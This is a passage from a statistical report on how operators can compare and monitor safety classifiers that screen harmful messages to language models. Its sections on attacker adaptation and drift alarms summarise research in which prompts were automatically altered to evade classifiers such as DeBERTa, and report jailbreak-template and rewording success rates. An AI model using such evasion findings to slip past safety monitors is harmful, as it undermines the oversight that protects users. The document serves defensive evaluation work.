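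Adjudicators also need a written rule for ambiguous cases. Some messages in Pal and colleagues' benchmark combine a legitimate request with a forbidden one, and the guardrail blocked 92% of these. Its false alarm rate was 3.6% if the rule is to block such messages and 17.1% if the rule is to allow them.

### What happens when reviewers see only flagged messages

A selective labels problem occurs when an earlier decision determines which cases get labels. The table below shows how this can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. It divides 1,000 messages by which of the two flagged them. A tenth of the messages are harmful, which is far more than in live traffic but keeps the numbers readable.

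| | Harmful | Harmless | Reviewed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 60 | 3 | Yes |
| Only the incumbent flags | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| Only the challenger flags | 25 | 6 | No |
| Neither flags | 5 | 885 | No |
| Total | 100 | 900 | |

The incumbent actually misses 30 of the 100 harmful messages, and the challenger misses 15. Each wrongly flags nine harmless messages, a false alarm rate of 1%.

Reviewers who look only at the incumbent's flags see the first two rows, which contain 70 harmful messages. The incumbent flagged all 70, so its measured miss rate is zero, as it would be for any incumbent, however bad. The challenger flagged 60 of them, so its measured miss rate is 14%. The comparison leaves out the 25 harmful messages that only the challenger caught, because nobody labelled them. The operator therefore keeps the incumbent, even though it misses twice as many harmful messages as the challenger.

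The false-alarm counts are biased in the other direction, in the challenger's favor, because reviewers see all nine of the incumbent's false alarms but only three of the challenger's. This isn't enough to offset the first bias here. If both kinds of error count equally, the incumbent looks better on the reviewed messages, with 9 errors to the challenger's 13, although it makes more errors in total, 39 to 24.

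Adding user reports helps only if readers report enough of the incumbent's misses. If they report a share $r$ of those misses, chosen at random, the operator counts $30r$ misses for the incumbent and $10+5r$ for the challenger. The challenger comes out ahead only when $r$ is above 40%. Using reports alone biases the comparison against the incumbent, because it missed every reported message. A mixture of flags and reports can therefore favour either classifier, depending on the share of misses that readers report.

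When the incumbent blocks a prompt, the language model never answers it, so a challenger that judges answers has no answer to score. If the operator trains a new in-house candidate on reviewed flags, all of its harmful training examples will be of kinds the incumbent already catches.

### Sampling across the scores of all candidates

In the two-classifier example, the operator could also review the challenger's flags, which would bring the total to 110 reviewed messages, 95 of them harmful. The incumbent misses 25 of these and the challenger 10. The resulting miss rates, 26% and 11%, are both too low because the five harmful messages that neither classifier flagged are still unlabelled. The difference of 15 misses is still correct. To compare the classifiers, reviewers need to label only the 47 messages on which the two disagree, since any message that both treat alike adds the same loss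 to each. Disagreements are informative only once they are labelled. Pal and colleagues warn that neither block rates nor disagreements between a shadow policy and the active one are estimates of error rates.

With eight candidates and a million messages a day, reviewers can label only a sample. They can still sample some kinds of message more heavily than others, provided that the operator records each message's probability of selection and corrects for it afterwards. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. Let $S$ be the set of labelled messages, and let $q_j$ be the probability with which the operator selected message $j$. Let $h_j$ be 1 if the message is harmful and 0 if not, and let $f_i(x_j)$ be 1 if candidate $i$ flags it and 0 if not. The estimated miss rate of candidate $i$ is

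$$\hat m_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in S} h_j\,\big(1-f_i(x_j)\big)/q_j}{\sum_{j\in S} h_j/q_j}.$$

The numerator estimates how many harmful messages the candidate missed in all the traffic, and the denominator estimates the total number of harmful messages. Each sum is right on average as long as every message had some chance of selection. If reviewers see only the messages the incumbent flagged, $q_j$ is zero for every message it passed, and no weighting can make up for their absence.

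A week's sample on the example service might look like this:

| Messages | Number | Harmful | Labels | Each label stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one candidate flags | 300,000 | 34,000 | 1,400 | 214 |
| None flags, but a score is near its threshold | 700,000 | 700 | 400 | 1,750 |
| All others | 6,000,000 | 300 | 200 | 30,000 |

The 2,000 labels would include about 159 harmful messages, nearly all from the first row, compared with ten in a random audit. If reviewers found one in the last row, it would stand for 30,000 messages and almost double the estimated amount of harm, so the estimated miss rates can be very noisy. But that message can't change the candidates' ranking, because they all missed it. An operator who cares only about the ranking can use most of the labels on the first row. Labels from the other two rows help estimate how much harm gets past all the candidates,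 and those rows may contain messages that a future candidate would catch.

The groups should depend on the scores of all the candidates. If the operator used the incumbent's scores alone, a harmful message that only the challenger flags could end up in the last group. The estimate would still be right on average, but a few such messages would largely determine it.

The operator must also keep the sampled text, or every candidate's scores on it. Pal and colleagues delete retained content on a fixed schedule, which is sensible for private conversations, but a candidate classifier introduced after the deletion can't be scored on those messages.

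Labels that an operator collects for training can be unsuitable for testing. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) updated a toxicity classifier with 800 recent comments chosen because they were difficult. The target mix included 35% toxic comments that the current classifier scored low, the largest group, and 25% harmless comments that it scored high. Training on this set raised the share of toxic comments caught in later data from the Civil Comments dataset from 84.5% to 87.8%, compared with 85.0% after training on a balanced random set. As a test set, the same comments would make the current classifier seem much worse than it is, because its own errors determined which comments were selected. Weighting can't correct this, because comments ranked below the cutoff had no chance of selection.

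### Attackers adapt to the classifier they face

Even a random audit can be biased against the incumbent classifier. People whose harmful messages the incumbent blocks can reword them until some get through, so recent traffic contains many messages written to get past it. A challenger in shadow mode hasn't blocked any messages, so nobody has had a reason to work around it. Researchers call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the data the model is later applied to. They call the problem strategic classification when people alter their inputs to get a better verdict.

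Suppose two classifiers would each miss 10% of 1,000 harmful messages, each from a different sender. The incumbent, which is in use, blocks 900 of them, and 300 of the blocked senders then find a wording that gets past it. The challenger would miss only 60 of those 300 reworded messages. Not counting failed rewordings, the incumbent misses 400 of 1,300 messages (31%) and the challenger would miss 160 (12%). If the operator switched, senders would start working around the challenger instead. If it is no harder to get past than the incumbent, its miss rate would also rise to 31%, and the improvement from switching would be temporary.

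Failed attempts make the comparison harder to interpret. If a sender fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth, the classifier in use has a miss rate of 10% on those messages, even though the harmful request got through. Counting senders or campaigns as well as messages would show this.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) provides laboratory evidence for part of the argument. An automated search altered harmful prompts until a classifier built on the language model DeBERTa scored them as safe. Llama Guard, which the search had not targeted, flagged 37 of the 49 prompts that got past the DeBERTa classifier, or 76%. Another untargeted classifier flagged 94%. An operator comparing classifiers on those prompts would measure a miss rate of 100% for DeBERTa and 24% for Llama Guard, but the search had selected the prompts because they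 fooled DeBERTa. When the search included two closely related classifiers at once, both scored 11 of 20 prompts as safe. An untargeted classifier's advantage can therefore shrink once attackers include it in their search.

The size of this bias in live traffic is uncertain. The search used the classifier's internal workings, which ordinary users cannot see. Methods closer to what users do were much less successful in Leong's tests. Reused jailbreak templates got past the fine-tuned classifiers 1% of the time, and automated rewording succeeded on 3.3% of prompts. With classifiers like these, users' adaptation may put the one in use at only a small disadvantage.

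An operator's own history is probably a better guide. If the miss rate climbed in the weeks after earlier switches, and the shadow scores of other classifiers showed no similar rise, adaptation is a likely cause. A limited rollout, in which the challenger blocks messages for a small share of users, also gives some information, but it may understate the eventual effect because few attackers will encounter the challenger. Adaptation lowers the incumbent's recent score, while reviewing only its flags raises it, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel.

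### Estimating performance from confidence

Labels are slow and expensive to get, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate performance without them. The simplest method uses the classifier's own scores. Scores are calibrated if they match the true frequency of harmful messages, so that 30% of messages scored 0.3 are harmful. If the scores are calibrated, the expected number of misses is the sum of the scores of the messages the classifier passed.

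Sandoval and Topcu prove a version of this result for the share of correct verdicts, and stress that it holds only while the scores are calibrated to current traffic. New attacks are likely to break that calibration. Suppose 1,000 copies of a new jailbreak arrive. Candidate A scores each one 0.01, candidate B scores each one 0.30, and both let them all through. The estimate is then ten misses for A and 300 for B, so A ranks higher even though both missed all 1,000 and B gave them higher scores.

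Experiments by Sandoval and Topcu suggest that a classifier's confidence is an especially poor guide to its misses. They trained small models, called probes, to predict when a classifier's verdict was wrong. Probes that used Llama Guard 3's internal activations identified 70% of its misses on one dataset, while probes that used only its confidence score identified 22%. The figures for WildGuard were 38% and 6%. The confidence scores were of little help because the classifiers had passed many of the harmful items with high confidence.

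Confidence can therefore rank candidates only if each one's scores are calibrated on current traffic, and checking that takes fresh labels. Confidence can also be unreliable as an alarm. Sandoval and Topcu adapted a known method that tracks how many predictions fall below a confidence threshold. Their version raised false alarms on all 90 of their unchanged test streams because the share of low-confidence items had moved from 6.1% to 7.3%.

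Another option is to reuse old labels and give more weight to old messages that resemble recent ones. If the weights were right, this could rank candidates, since all would be scored on the same weighted messages. Leong tried such weighting as part of a method for deciding when a classifier should abstain. For three of four classifiers, the model meant to measure resemblance separated old from new messages perfectly. It then gave every old message the minimum weight, which is equivalent to no reweighting, and the procedure gave no sign of the failure. Compressing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 dimensions fixed this for two of them on one kind of shift. The test was harsh because the old messages were all harmless and the new ones all harmful. But no weighting can help with a new attack that has no counterpart among the old messages.

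### Alarms that watch for change

A drift alarm goes off when recent data differs too much from data in a reference period. Leong tested one that compares the cumulative distribution of a classifier's last 100 or 200 scores with that of the reference scores. It goes off when the largest gap between the two curves, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, passes a threshold.

The main experiment had 800 runs, covering four classifiers and five kinds of shift. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. In 86.8% of runs, the alarm sounded after the change and did not sound in a paired stream with no change. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm took about 40 prompts on average to sound.

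These alarms detected a change in scores, and Leong states that they do not measure a loss of accuracy. The shifted prompts were mostly harmful, so even a classifier that caught every one would have set off the alarm. In one of the five kinds of shift, the software cut long prompts to their first 1,000 characters, which left 200 of the 300 with only harmless text, and the alarms still went off. The alarms could also miss classifier errors. In a separate test with 22 of the prompts altered to evade DeBERTa, the alarm on DeBERTa's own scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs because DeBERTa scored the prompts as safe.

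Ordinary variety in harmless traffic can also cause false alarms. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code and creative writing, the false alarm rate for DeBERTa's monitor rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on representative traffic should reduce the false alarm rate. Leong's paper is a single-author preprint that lists nineteen corrections to its previous version, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

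Alarms that react to shifts in a classifier's scores cannot rank candidates, because they show how soon the scores moved, not how many harmful prompts the classifier caught. The alarms on DeBERTa and a similar small classifier took 28 to 35 prompts to react to paraphrased harmful prompts, while those on Llama Guard and ShieldGemma took 70 to 86.

Xin and colleagues tested several alarms on the same change in traffic, comparing a toxicity classifier's reference data from earlier Civil Comments with 6,500 comments from 2017. Their measure of overall change in the text was 0.0775, well below its alarm level of 0.30. But the share of comments attacking people for their identity rose by 3.25 percentage points, and the share of all comments that were toxic and that the classifier missed rose by 1.23 points. Both increases exceeded their alarm levels of 0.5.

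Xin and colleagues conclude that global measures can overlook changes in particular kinds of harm. Their results also show that the three alarms that went off all relied on human annotations or true labels. None of the four alarms that an operator could run without labels went off. Those four tracked the text, the classifier's uncertainty, its average toxicity score and its share of toxic verdicts.

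Alarms that don't use labels did better when the change was more extreme. Xin and colleagues tested a classifier trained on one set of comments on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to defeat classifiers. Its accuracy was only 56%. Uncertainty, average score and the share of toxic verdicts all rose enough to trigger their alarms. The global text measure reached 0.28, still below its alarm threshold of 0.30, so its failure in both tests may be due as much to a high threshold as to the measure itself.

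Measures of the text or of identity attacks have the same value whichever classifier is in use, so they can't help choose between candidates. The count of missed toxic comments can help, but only because it uses labels. For live use, Xin and colleagues suggest replacing the true labels with delayed reviews or other weak signals, which brings back the biases of those sources.

### Predicting a classifier's errors

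A more direct approach trains a second model to predict where the first one goes wrong. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace true errors with predicted ones and raise an alarm when too many predictions look like errors. They set the threshold using labelled data from before deployment. The false alarm rate stays within a chosen limit, provided cases that only look like errors do not become more common than in the original data. Amoukou and colleagues say this condition may not hold exactly, but violations were small in their experiments.

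Even a poor error predictor can find many of the high-error cases. In tests on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health data, the predictor explained less than 30% of the variation in error but identified between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases. Usually, at least three quarters of the cases it selected did have high error. None of these tests involved text or attackers.

The alarm uses a lower bound on the classifier's error rate, because it leaves out errors the predictor doesn't detect. These bounds can't establish which of two classifiers is better. If A errs on at least 5% of messages and B on at least 3%, B may still have the higher error rate. The lack of an alarm is also only weak evidence that a classifier is doing well.

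Sandoval and Topcu built their error predictor specifically for safety classifiers. It uses the probes described above, one for messages the classifier passes and another for messages it flags, because a wrong pass is always a miss and a wrong flag is always a false alarm. The correction layer reverses a verdict when the probes estimate that its chance of being wrong is above 50%. By the judge's labels, it caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had passed.

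Each test of the alarm based on internal signals gradually added one category of harmful material to a stream of Llama Guard 3's traffic. The alarm went off in all 100 tests, which covered ten categories, when the added material made up a median of 11.5% of the stream. It also went off in 14 of 90 streams with no change. A simpler alarm based on the classifier's scores detected all 100 changes too, at a median of 13.4%, and had no false alarms. So the internal signals helped a lot in correcting individual verdicts but offered no clear advantage as an alarm.

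On the example service, a new attack that made up 11.5% of traffic would send 115,000 messages a day, 23 times the usual number of harmful messages. Smaller campaigns could do a lot of damage before setting off such an alarm. In two of five longer simulations, a later campaign never triggered the alarm, after the system had added earlier campaigns to its baseline for normal traffic. The procedure collected no labels without an alarm, so it could not confirm that the campaign was harmless.

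In principle, an operator could give each candidate classifier its own probes and rank the classifiers by predicted error. Sandoval and Topcu did not test this. It would require access to each classifier's internals, which rules out most commercial ones. It would also require recent labels to calibrate each set of probes, and the operator could use those labels to compare the classifiers directly.

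Error predictions may be more useful for deciding which messages reviewers should label. An operator can sample more heavily where the probes predict a miss or where one candidate's scores have shifted, as long as every message has some chance of being selected. Inverse-probability weighting then corrects for the uneven sampling. Poor predictions make the estimates noisier but don't bias them toward any candidate.

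## How much a small window of labels can tell

Even if the recent labels are unbiased, an operator may have too few of them to tell two candidates apart. On the example service, a week's random labels include only about ten harmful messages, and only those help measure a miss rate. The methods for drawing conclusions from so few examples are mostly standard statistics. Researchers have recently tested several of them on language models, but less often on safety classifiers.

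### The margin of error on a miss rate

If a candidate misses $k$ of the $n$ harmful items in the window, its measured miss rate is $\hat m=k/n$. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in that measurement, is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat m(1-\hat m)}{n}}.$$

The usual 95% interval, $\hat m\pm1.96\,\text{SE}$, works badly for small $n$ because it treats the chance error as following a normal curve. If a candidate misses none of ten items, the formula gives an interval of zero width around a miss rate of zero. Yet a candidate with a true miss rate of 10% has a 35% chance of catching all ten.

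The Wilson interval avoids this by working out the standard error separately for each possible true rate, and keeping every rate that would make the observed count unsurprising. With $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat m+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat m(1-\hat m)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

| Misses | Standard error (points) | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
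|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 1 of 10 | 9.5 | −9% to 29% | 2% to 40% |
| 10 of 100 | 3.0 | 4% to 16% | 6% to 17% |

A candidate that misses one of the week's ten harmful messages might therefore let through between about 90 and 2,000 harmful messages a day.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small tests with known true scores and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true score. With 100 items, the normal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one stayed close to their stated confidence levels even in much smaller samples. The simulated true scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which favors the normal interval. With ten items and a true miss rate of 10%, the normal interval contains the true rate only 65% of the time, compared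 with 93% for Wilson.

### Choosing between two candidates

An operator can often choose well without knowing either miss rate precisely. Take two candidates, R, which misses 10% of harmful messages, and S, which misses 15%. Suppose at first that their errors are independent, as they would be if reviewers tested each on different messages. The standard error of the measured gap is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10\times0.90+0.15\times0.85}{n}}.$$

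With ten harmful messages, this is 14.7 points, almost three times the true gap. An operator who picks whichever candidate missed fewer of them will pick S about 37% of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin. That figure counts half of the ties as picks for S, and ties occur in about a quarter of such windows. With 100 harmful messages, the chance of picking S falls to 14%, but collecting that many would take ten weeks of random labeling, and some of the labels may no longer represent current traffic.

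Scoring both candidates on the same messages helps, because classifiers tend to find the same messages hard. Suppose that both miss 7% of harmful messages, only R misses another 3%, and only S misses another 8%. A typical 100 harmful messages would then look like this:

| | S flags | S misses |
|---|---|---|
| R flags | 82 | 8 |
| R misses | 3 | 7 |

The 82 messages that both catch and the seven that both miss cannot affect the comparison. If $d$ is the share of harmful messages on which the candidates disagree, here 11%, and $\delta$ is the true gap, the standard error of the measured gap is

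$$\sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}}.$$

With 100 harmful messages this comes to 3.3 points, and the chance of picking S drops from 14% to about 6%. With only ten harmful messages, the chance of picking S is 31%.

McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses the same idea to check whether a gap could be due to chance. If R and S were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. Eight or more of eleven tosses land on a given side 11% of the time, so the eight-to-three split in the table above doesn't meet the usual 5% standard, though a nine-to-two split would. Even if every disagreement favoured the same candidate, the result would meet that standard only with at least five disagreements, and a typical week of random labels would contain only one harmful message on which R and S disagree.

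With 100 harmful messages, an operator who picks the candidate with fewer misses will choose the better one about 94% of the time, although a typical result would not be statistically significant. An operator who has to use one of the two can reasonably act on this weaker evidence. Replacing a classifier that already works has drawbacks, which may justify a stricter standard.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used McNemar's test in *When LLMs get significantly worse* to check whether compressed versions of language models had lost accuracy. On 25,282 test questions, the test detected a drop of 0.79 percentage points in a version of Llama-3.1 8B that ran part of its computation at lower precision. They calculate that treating the two models' scores as independent would typically overstate the noise by a factor of about 2.2. Compressed models agree with their originals on most questions,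 so pairing the scores reduces the noise more than it would for most pairs of safety classifiers. For R and S, ignoring the pairing overstates the noise by a factor of 1.4, which is equivalent to discarding half the labels.

### How many labels a gap requires

The same standard error shows how many harmful messages an operator needs. The operator picks the wrong candidate when chance error outweighs the true gap. To keep the probability of that below some limit, the gap must be at least $z$ standard errors, where $z$ is 1.28 for a 90% chance of choosing correctly and 1.645 for 95%. Setting $\delta=z\sqrt{(d-\delta^2)/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

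$$n=\frac{z^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

An operator who wants a significance test to confirm the gap needs a larger $z$. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, $z$ is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. The table assumes that the candidates disagree on 11% of harmful messages.

| Aim | 5-point gap | 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of choosing the better candidate | 71 harmful messages, 7 weeks | 450 harmful messages, 45 weeks |
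| 95% chance of choosing the better candidate | 117 harmful messages, 12 weeks | 742 harmful messages, 74 weeks |
| 80% chance of a significant result | 338 harmful messages, 34 weeks | 2,151 harmful messages, 215 weeks |

Labeling a random sample of traffic is too slow for detecting small gaps between classifiers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about tests of language models. In its illustrative case, detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, and it suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000.

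Picking the worse candidate does less harm when the gap is small, so there is little reason to wait four years for proof. With 100 harmful messages and a two-point gap, the operator picks the worse candidate 27% of the time, but the miss rate rises by an average of only about half a percentage point across all such choices, or 27 more missed harmful messages a day on the example service.

The operator has to estimate $d$ from earlier windows before using the formula. For a given gap, more disagreement means more noise, so an in-house classifier and its retrained successor are easier to compare than two unrelated products. If R and S made their errors independently, they would disagree on 22% of harmful messages, and a significant result would take 683 harmful messages instead of 338. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates sample sizes like these and can simulate two models that tend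 to make errors on the same items.

### Why a window may hold less than it seems to

All these formulas assume that each harmful message is an independent draw. In practice many of them are copies. If a classifier recognises one message from a spam campaign, it will probably recognise the rest, so the tenth copy adds little. Suppose that harmful messages come in campaigns of $m$, and that $\rho$ is the correlation between the results on two messages from the same campaign, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The effective sample size is the number of independent messages that would give the same precision:

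$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If 100 harmful messages come from ten campaigns of ten messages each, and $\rho$ is 0.5, they give about as much information as 18 independent messages. The Wilson interval around a miss rate of 10% widens from 6–17% to about 3–31%. If the same correlation applies to the gap between R and S, the chance of picking S rises from 6% to 26%. With the same $\rho$, the roughly 3,000 website jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues generated from 76 templates would be equivalent to about 150 independent ones.

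Grouping can greatly increase the uncertainty of real test results. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error, so the questions gave only as much information as about a ninth as many independent ones. His correction sums the products of the errors within each group, which works when there are many groups. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with few groups, it still gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly had the right coverage. An operator whose window contains ten campaigns should probably treat it as a sample of ten, however many labels it holds.

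Unequal sampling weights also reduce the effective sample size. If labelled harmful message $j$ stands for $w_j$ messages in the traffic, a standard approximation is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

In the earlier sampling plan, which used all eight candidates' scores, each label in one group stands for 30,000 messages. Finding a single harmful message in that group would cut the effective sample size for the miss rates from about 159 to less than five, but it would not change the ranking.

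Reviewers' mistakes tend to make the gap between two candidates look smaller. When the candidates disagree about a message, one of them must be right, and a wrong label credits the other. Suppose reviewers err at random on 10% of such messages, and a false alarm counts as much as a miss. An expected split of eight to three then becomes 7.5 to 3.5, the gap shrinks from five points to four, and the operator needs about 60% more labels. A second reviewer is therefore most useful on the messages where the candidates disagree.

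A candidate's verdicts can also vary from run to run. Kübler and colleagues ran the same language model twice with identical settings, and 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong because of tiny rounding differences. Running it on different hardware or serving software changed up to 2.8%. A classifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict could show similar variation. Variation this small hardly matters when candidates disagree on 11% of harmful messages, but it could account for many of the disagreements between a classifier and a lightly updated version of it. Scoring each message several times and averaging the scores reduces this variation. In one of Miller's hypothetical tests, with 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

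Operators often want to know which candidate is best for a particular language or type of harm, but splitting the labels this way leaves fewer messages for each comparison. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of routing decisions in twelve languages, has 322 test items, or about 26 per language. Its developers calculate that if two systems disagree on a quarter of the items in one language, the gap between them must be 34 points to have an 80% chance of being significant at the 1% level. That is impossible, because the gap can't be larger than the share of items on which they disagree, which here is 25%. The developers sensibly do not rank systems by language. The full set of 322 items separated 55 of the 78 pairs of systems on the leaderboard.

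### Very low false alarm rates

Harmless messages are plentiful, so false alarm rates are usually easier to measure than miss rates. If the false alarm rate is 1%, a week's random labels contain about 20 false alarms, and the Wilson interval runs from 0.65% to 1.5%. If the rate is 0.1%, they contain about two, and the interval runs from 0.03% to 0.36%. On the example service, this second interval means roughly 270 to 3,600 wrongly flagged messages a day.

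The precision of a measured false-alarm rate depends on the number of false alarms, not the number of harmless messages. With $k$ false alarms, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the measured rate. Reducing the error to a tenth of the rate takes about 100 false alarms, so at a rate of 0.1%, reviewers need to label about 100,000 random harmless messages. Even showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless messages with no false alarms.

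Thresholds have the same problem. Piet and colleagues' strictest threshold is based on only about 20 false alarms, so its actual false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.07% to 0.16%.

An operator can estimate false alarms with far fewer labels by sampling only the messages that a candidate flagged, because every false alarm is among them. Suppose a candidate has a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10%. It flags about 5,500 messages a day, of which 18% are harmless. If reviewers label 500 of those flags at random, they can estimate the number of false alarms as 995 a day with a standard error of about 95. Random sampling of all traffic would take around 100,000 labels to reach the same precision. A challenger in shadow mode also flags messages, so the method works for every candidate.

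Labeling only flagged messages doesn't reveal misses, which are among the messages that nobody flagged. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) therefore used two samples to assess moderation on the social network Bluesky. Human annotators judged 83.7% of a sample of flagged posts to be harmful, which suggests that few flags were false alarms. But in a random sample of all posts, the service had flagged only 22.2% of the harmful ones.

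### Getting more from the same labels

The plan that yields about 159 harmful messages a week uses stratified sampling, which means reviewers sample each group of messages separately. With that many harmful messages, the chance of picking S over R falls from 31% to about 3%, provided the messages are reasonably independent. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* that random sampling within fixed groups can also support an upper limit on the current error rate that remains valid however often the operator checks it.

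If the operator only wants to know which of two candidates is better, labelling only the messages on which they disagree saves more labels. Suppose that R and S share half of their false alarms. They then disagree on about 73,500 of the week's seven million messages, and 3,850 of those 73,500 are harmful. Two thousand labels drawn at random from the disagreements would include about 105 harmful messages. A random sample of all traffic would need 190,000 labels to include as many harmful messages on which R and S disagree.

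Eight candidates form 28 pairs to compare, although one labelled message often counts for several pairs. Picking the lowest of eight noisy scores also introduces a bias, which more careful sampling reduces but does not remove.

Kübler and colleagues measured a saving of this kind on language models. They ran one model ten times, with some randomness, on 12,032 exam questions, and it got nearly half of them right every time or wrong every time. After those questions were dropped, the rest still contained 86% of the disagreements between the original model and one compressed version, and 89% of those with another. (The reported numbers of dropped and kept questions do not quite add up to the total.) The saving is modest compared with the one for R and S because disagreements were common, at 15% to 21% of all questions.

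Active testing goes further and sets each item's chance of selection by how much its label is likely to reduce the error in the estimate. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) tried this in simulated audits of online comments that people had already labelled in full. The audits estimated patterns in conversations, such as the spread of toxicity from a comment to its replies. The active method favoured comments that had a large weight in the estimate and that a model was uncertain about, and it drew half of its sample evenly so that every comment could be selected. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time in 47 combinations of dataset, estimated quantity and budget with even sampling, 12 with stratified sampling and nine with active sampling. Better sampling therefore made the stated margins of error more reliable, which matters for small windows.

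The model that guides the sampling must not also supply the labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a content platform that follows this rule. The platform's risk score affects a post's chance of selection but is never used as its label.

### Many cheap labels corrected by a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a small human-labelled sample to measure and remove the bias that comes from a language model's errors as a judge. Let $h_j$ be the human label for message $j$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), $g_j$ the model's label, $m$ the number of messages with human labels, and $\bar g$ the share of a much larger set that the model calls harmful. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate of the true harmful share as

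$$\hat\theta=\lambda\,\bar g+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(h_j-\lambda g_j\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight the model's labels receive. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 1 and the model calls 14% of the large set harmful. On the human-labelled sample, it calls 13% harmful and the reviewers 10%. The model overstates harm by three points, so the estimate is 11%. This is right on average however biased the model is, as long as the human sample is random and its labels are correct. For two candidates, an operator can estimate the harmful share among messages that only R flags and among those that only S flags, which together give the gap in misses.

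How much this saves depends on the model's accuracy and on how common harm is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance for $\lambda=1$. A model might be right about 99% of harmless messages and 90% of harmful ones. On the example service's random traffic, where 0.5% of messages are harmful, the correction with $\lambda=1$ would then double the variance compared with using the human labels alone, because the model's false positives outnumber the harmful messages. With the best $\lambda$, the correction would reduce the variance, but only as much as having about 1.4 times as many human labels.

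The same model would help much more on messages that at least one candidate flags, about 11% of which are harmful. Each human label there would be as informative as about five without the model, though this is probably optimistic because flagged messages are harder to judge. If the model were wrong about 10% of the harmless flagged messages, the figure would fall to 1.7. An operator should therefore stratify first and use the model's labels within the groups where harm is common. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels needed, which match the standard formulas when the model's labels are uninformative.

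Experiments also show that adding a model's judgements to human labels can help only a little. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) combined 100 to 500 human preference judgements with 1,000 or 2,000 judgements by a language model. The model agreed only weakly with people, and the standard method with a tuned $\lambda$ improved the estimates only marginally. A version that first learned where the model's judgements matched human ones did significantly better.

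Skipping the correction is much worse. In the simulated comment audits, one method used human labels to recalibrate a model's scores and then averaged the scores over all comments. Its 95% intervals contained the true value in 21% of audits with 250 human labels but in only 5% with 8,000, because the extra labels narrowed the interval around a wrong value.

Most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that the operator fixes the sampling plan in advance, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out. An operator who uses the morning's labels to choose what reviewers see that afternoon must either use a newer version that allows for this or switch to fixing the plan at the start of each week.

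## How far back the evaluation window should reach

Careful sampling makes better use of this week's labels, but the operator also has last month's, which are already paid for. The methods for deciding how many older labels to include come from statistics, and researchers have tested them on house prices, stock returns and similar data. Only one experiment in this section uses safety classifiers, and it examines what happens when the language model underneath a classifier changes.

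### Drift against noise

Candidates R and S miss 10% and 15% of harmful messages. The stratified sampling plan finds about 159 harmful messages a week. If some of these are copies, so that together they carry as much information as 100 independent messages, one week's labels measure the gap between R and S with a standard error of 3.3 percentage points.

Let $\Delta_t$ be the true gap this week, $\bar\Delta_k$ the true average gap over the latest $k$ weeks, and $\hat\Delta_k$ the measured average. Chance separates the measured average from the true one, and drift separates the true average from this week's gap, so

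$$|\hat\Delta_k-\Delta_t|\;\le\;\max_{t-k<j\le t}|\Delta_j-\Delta_t|\;+\;|\hat\Delta_k-\bar\Delta_k| .$$

If the gap moves by at most $D$ points a week, the oldest week in the window is at most $(k-1)D$ points out of date. If one week's noise is $s$, averaging $k$ weeks reduces it to $s/\sqrt{k}$. The total error is then at most about

$$(k-1)D+\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}},\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad k^*=\Big(\frac{s}{2D}\Big)^{2/3}.$$

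When $s$ is 3.3 points, the best window is 2.2 weeks if drift is 0.5 points a week and 6.5 weeks if drift is 0.1 points a week. The table shows the error bound in percentage points.

| Weeks in the window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift of 0.5 points a week | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 13.1 |
| Drift of 0.1 points a week | 3.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

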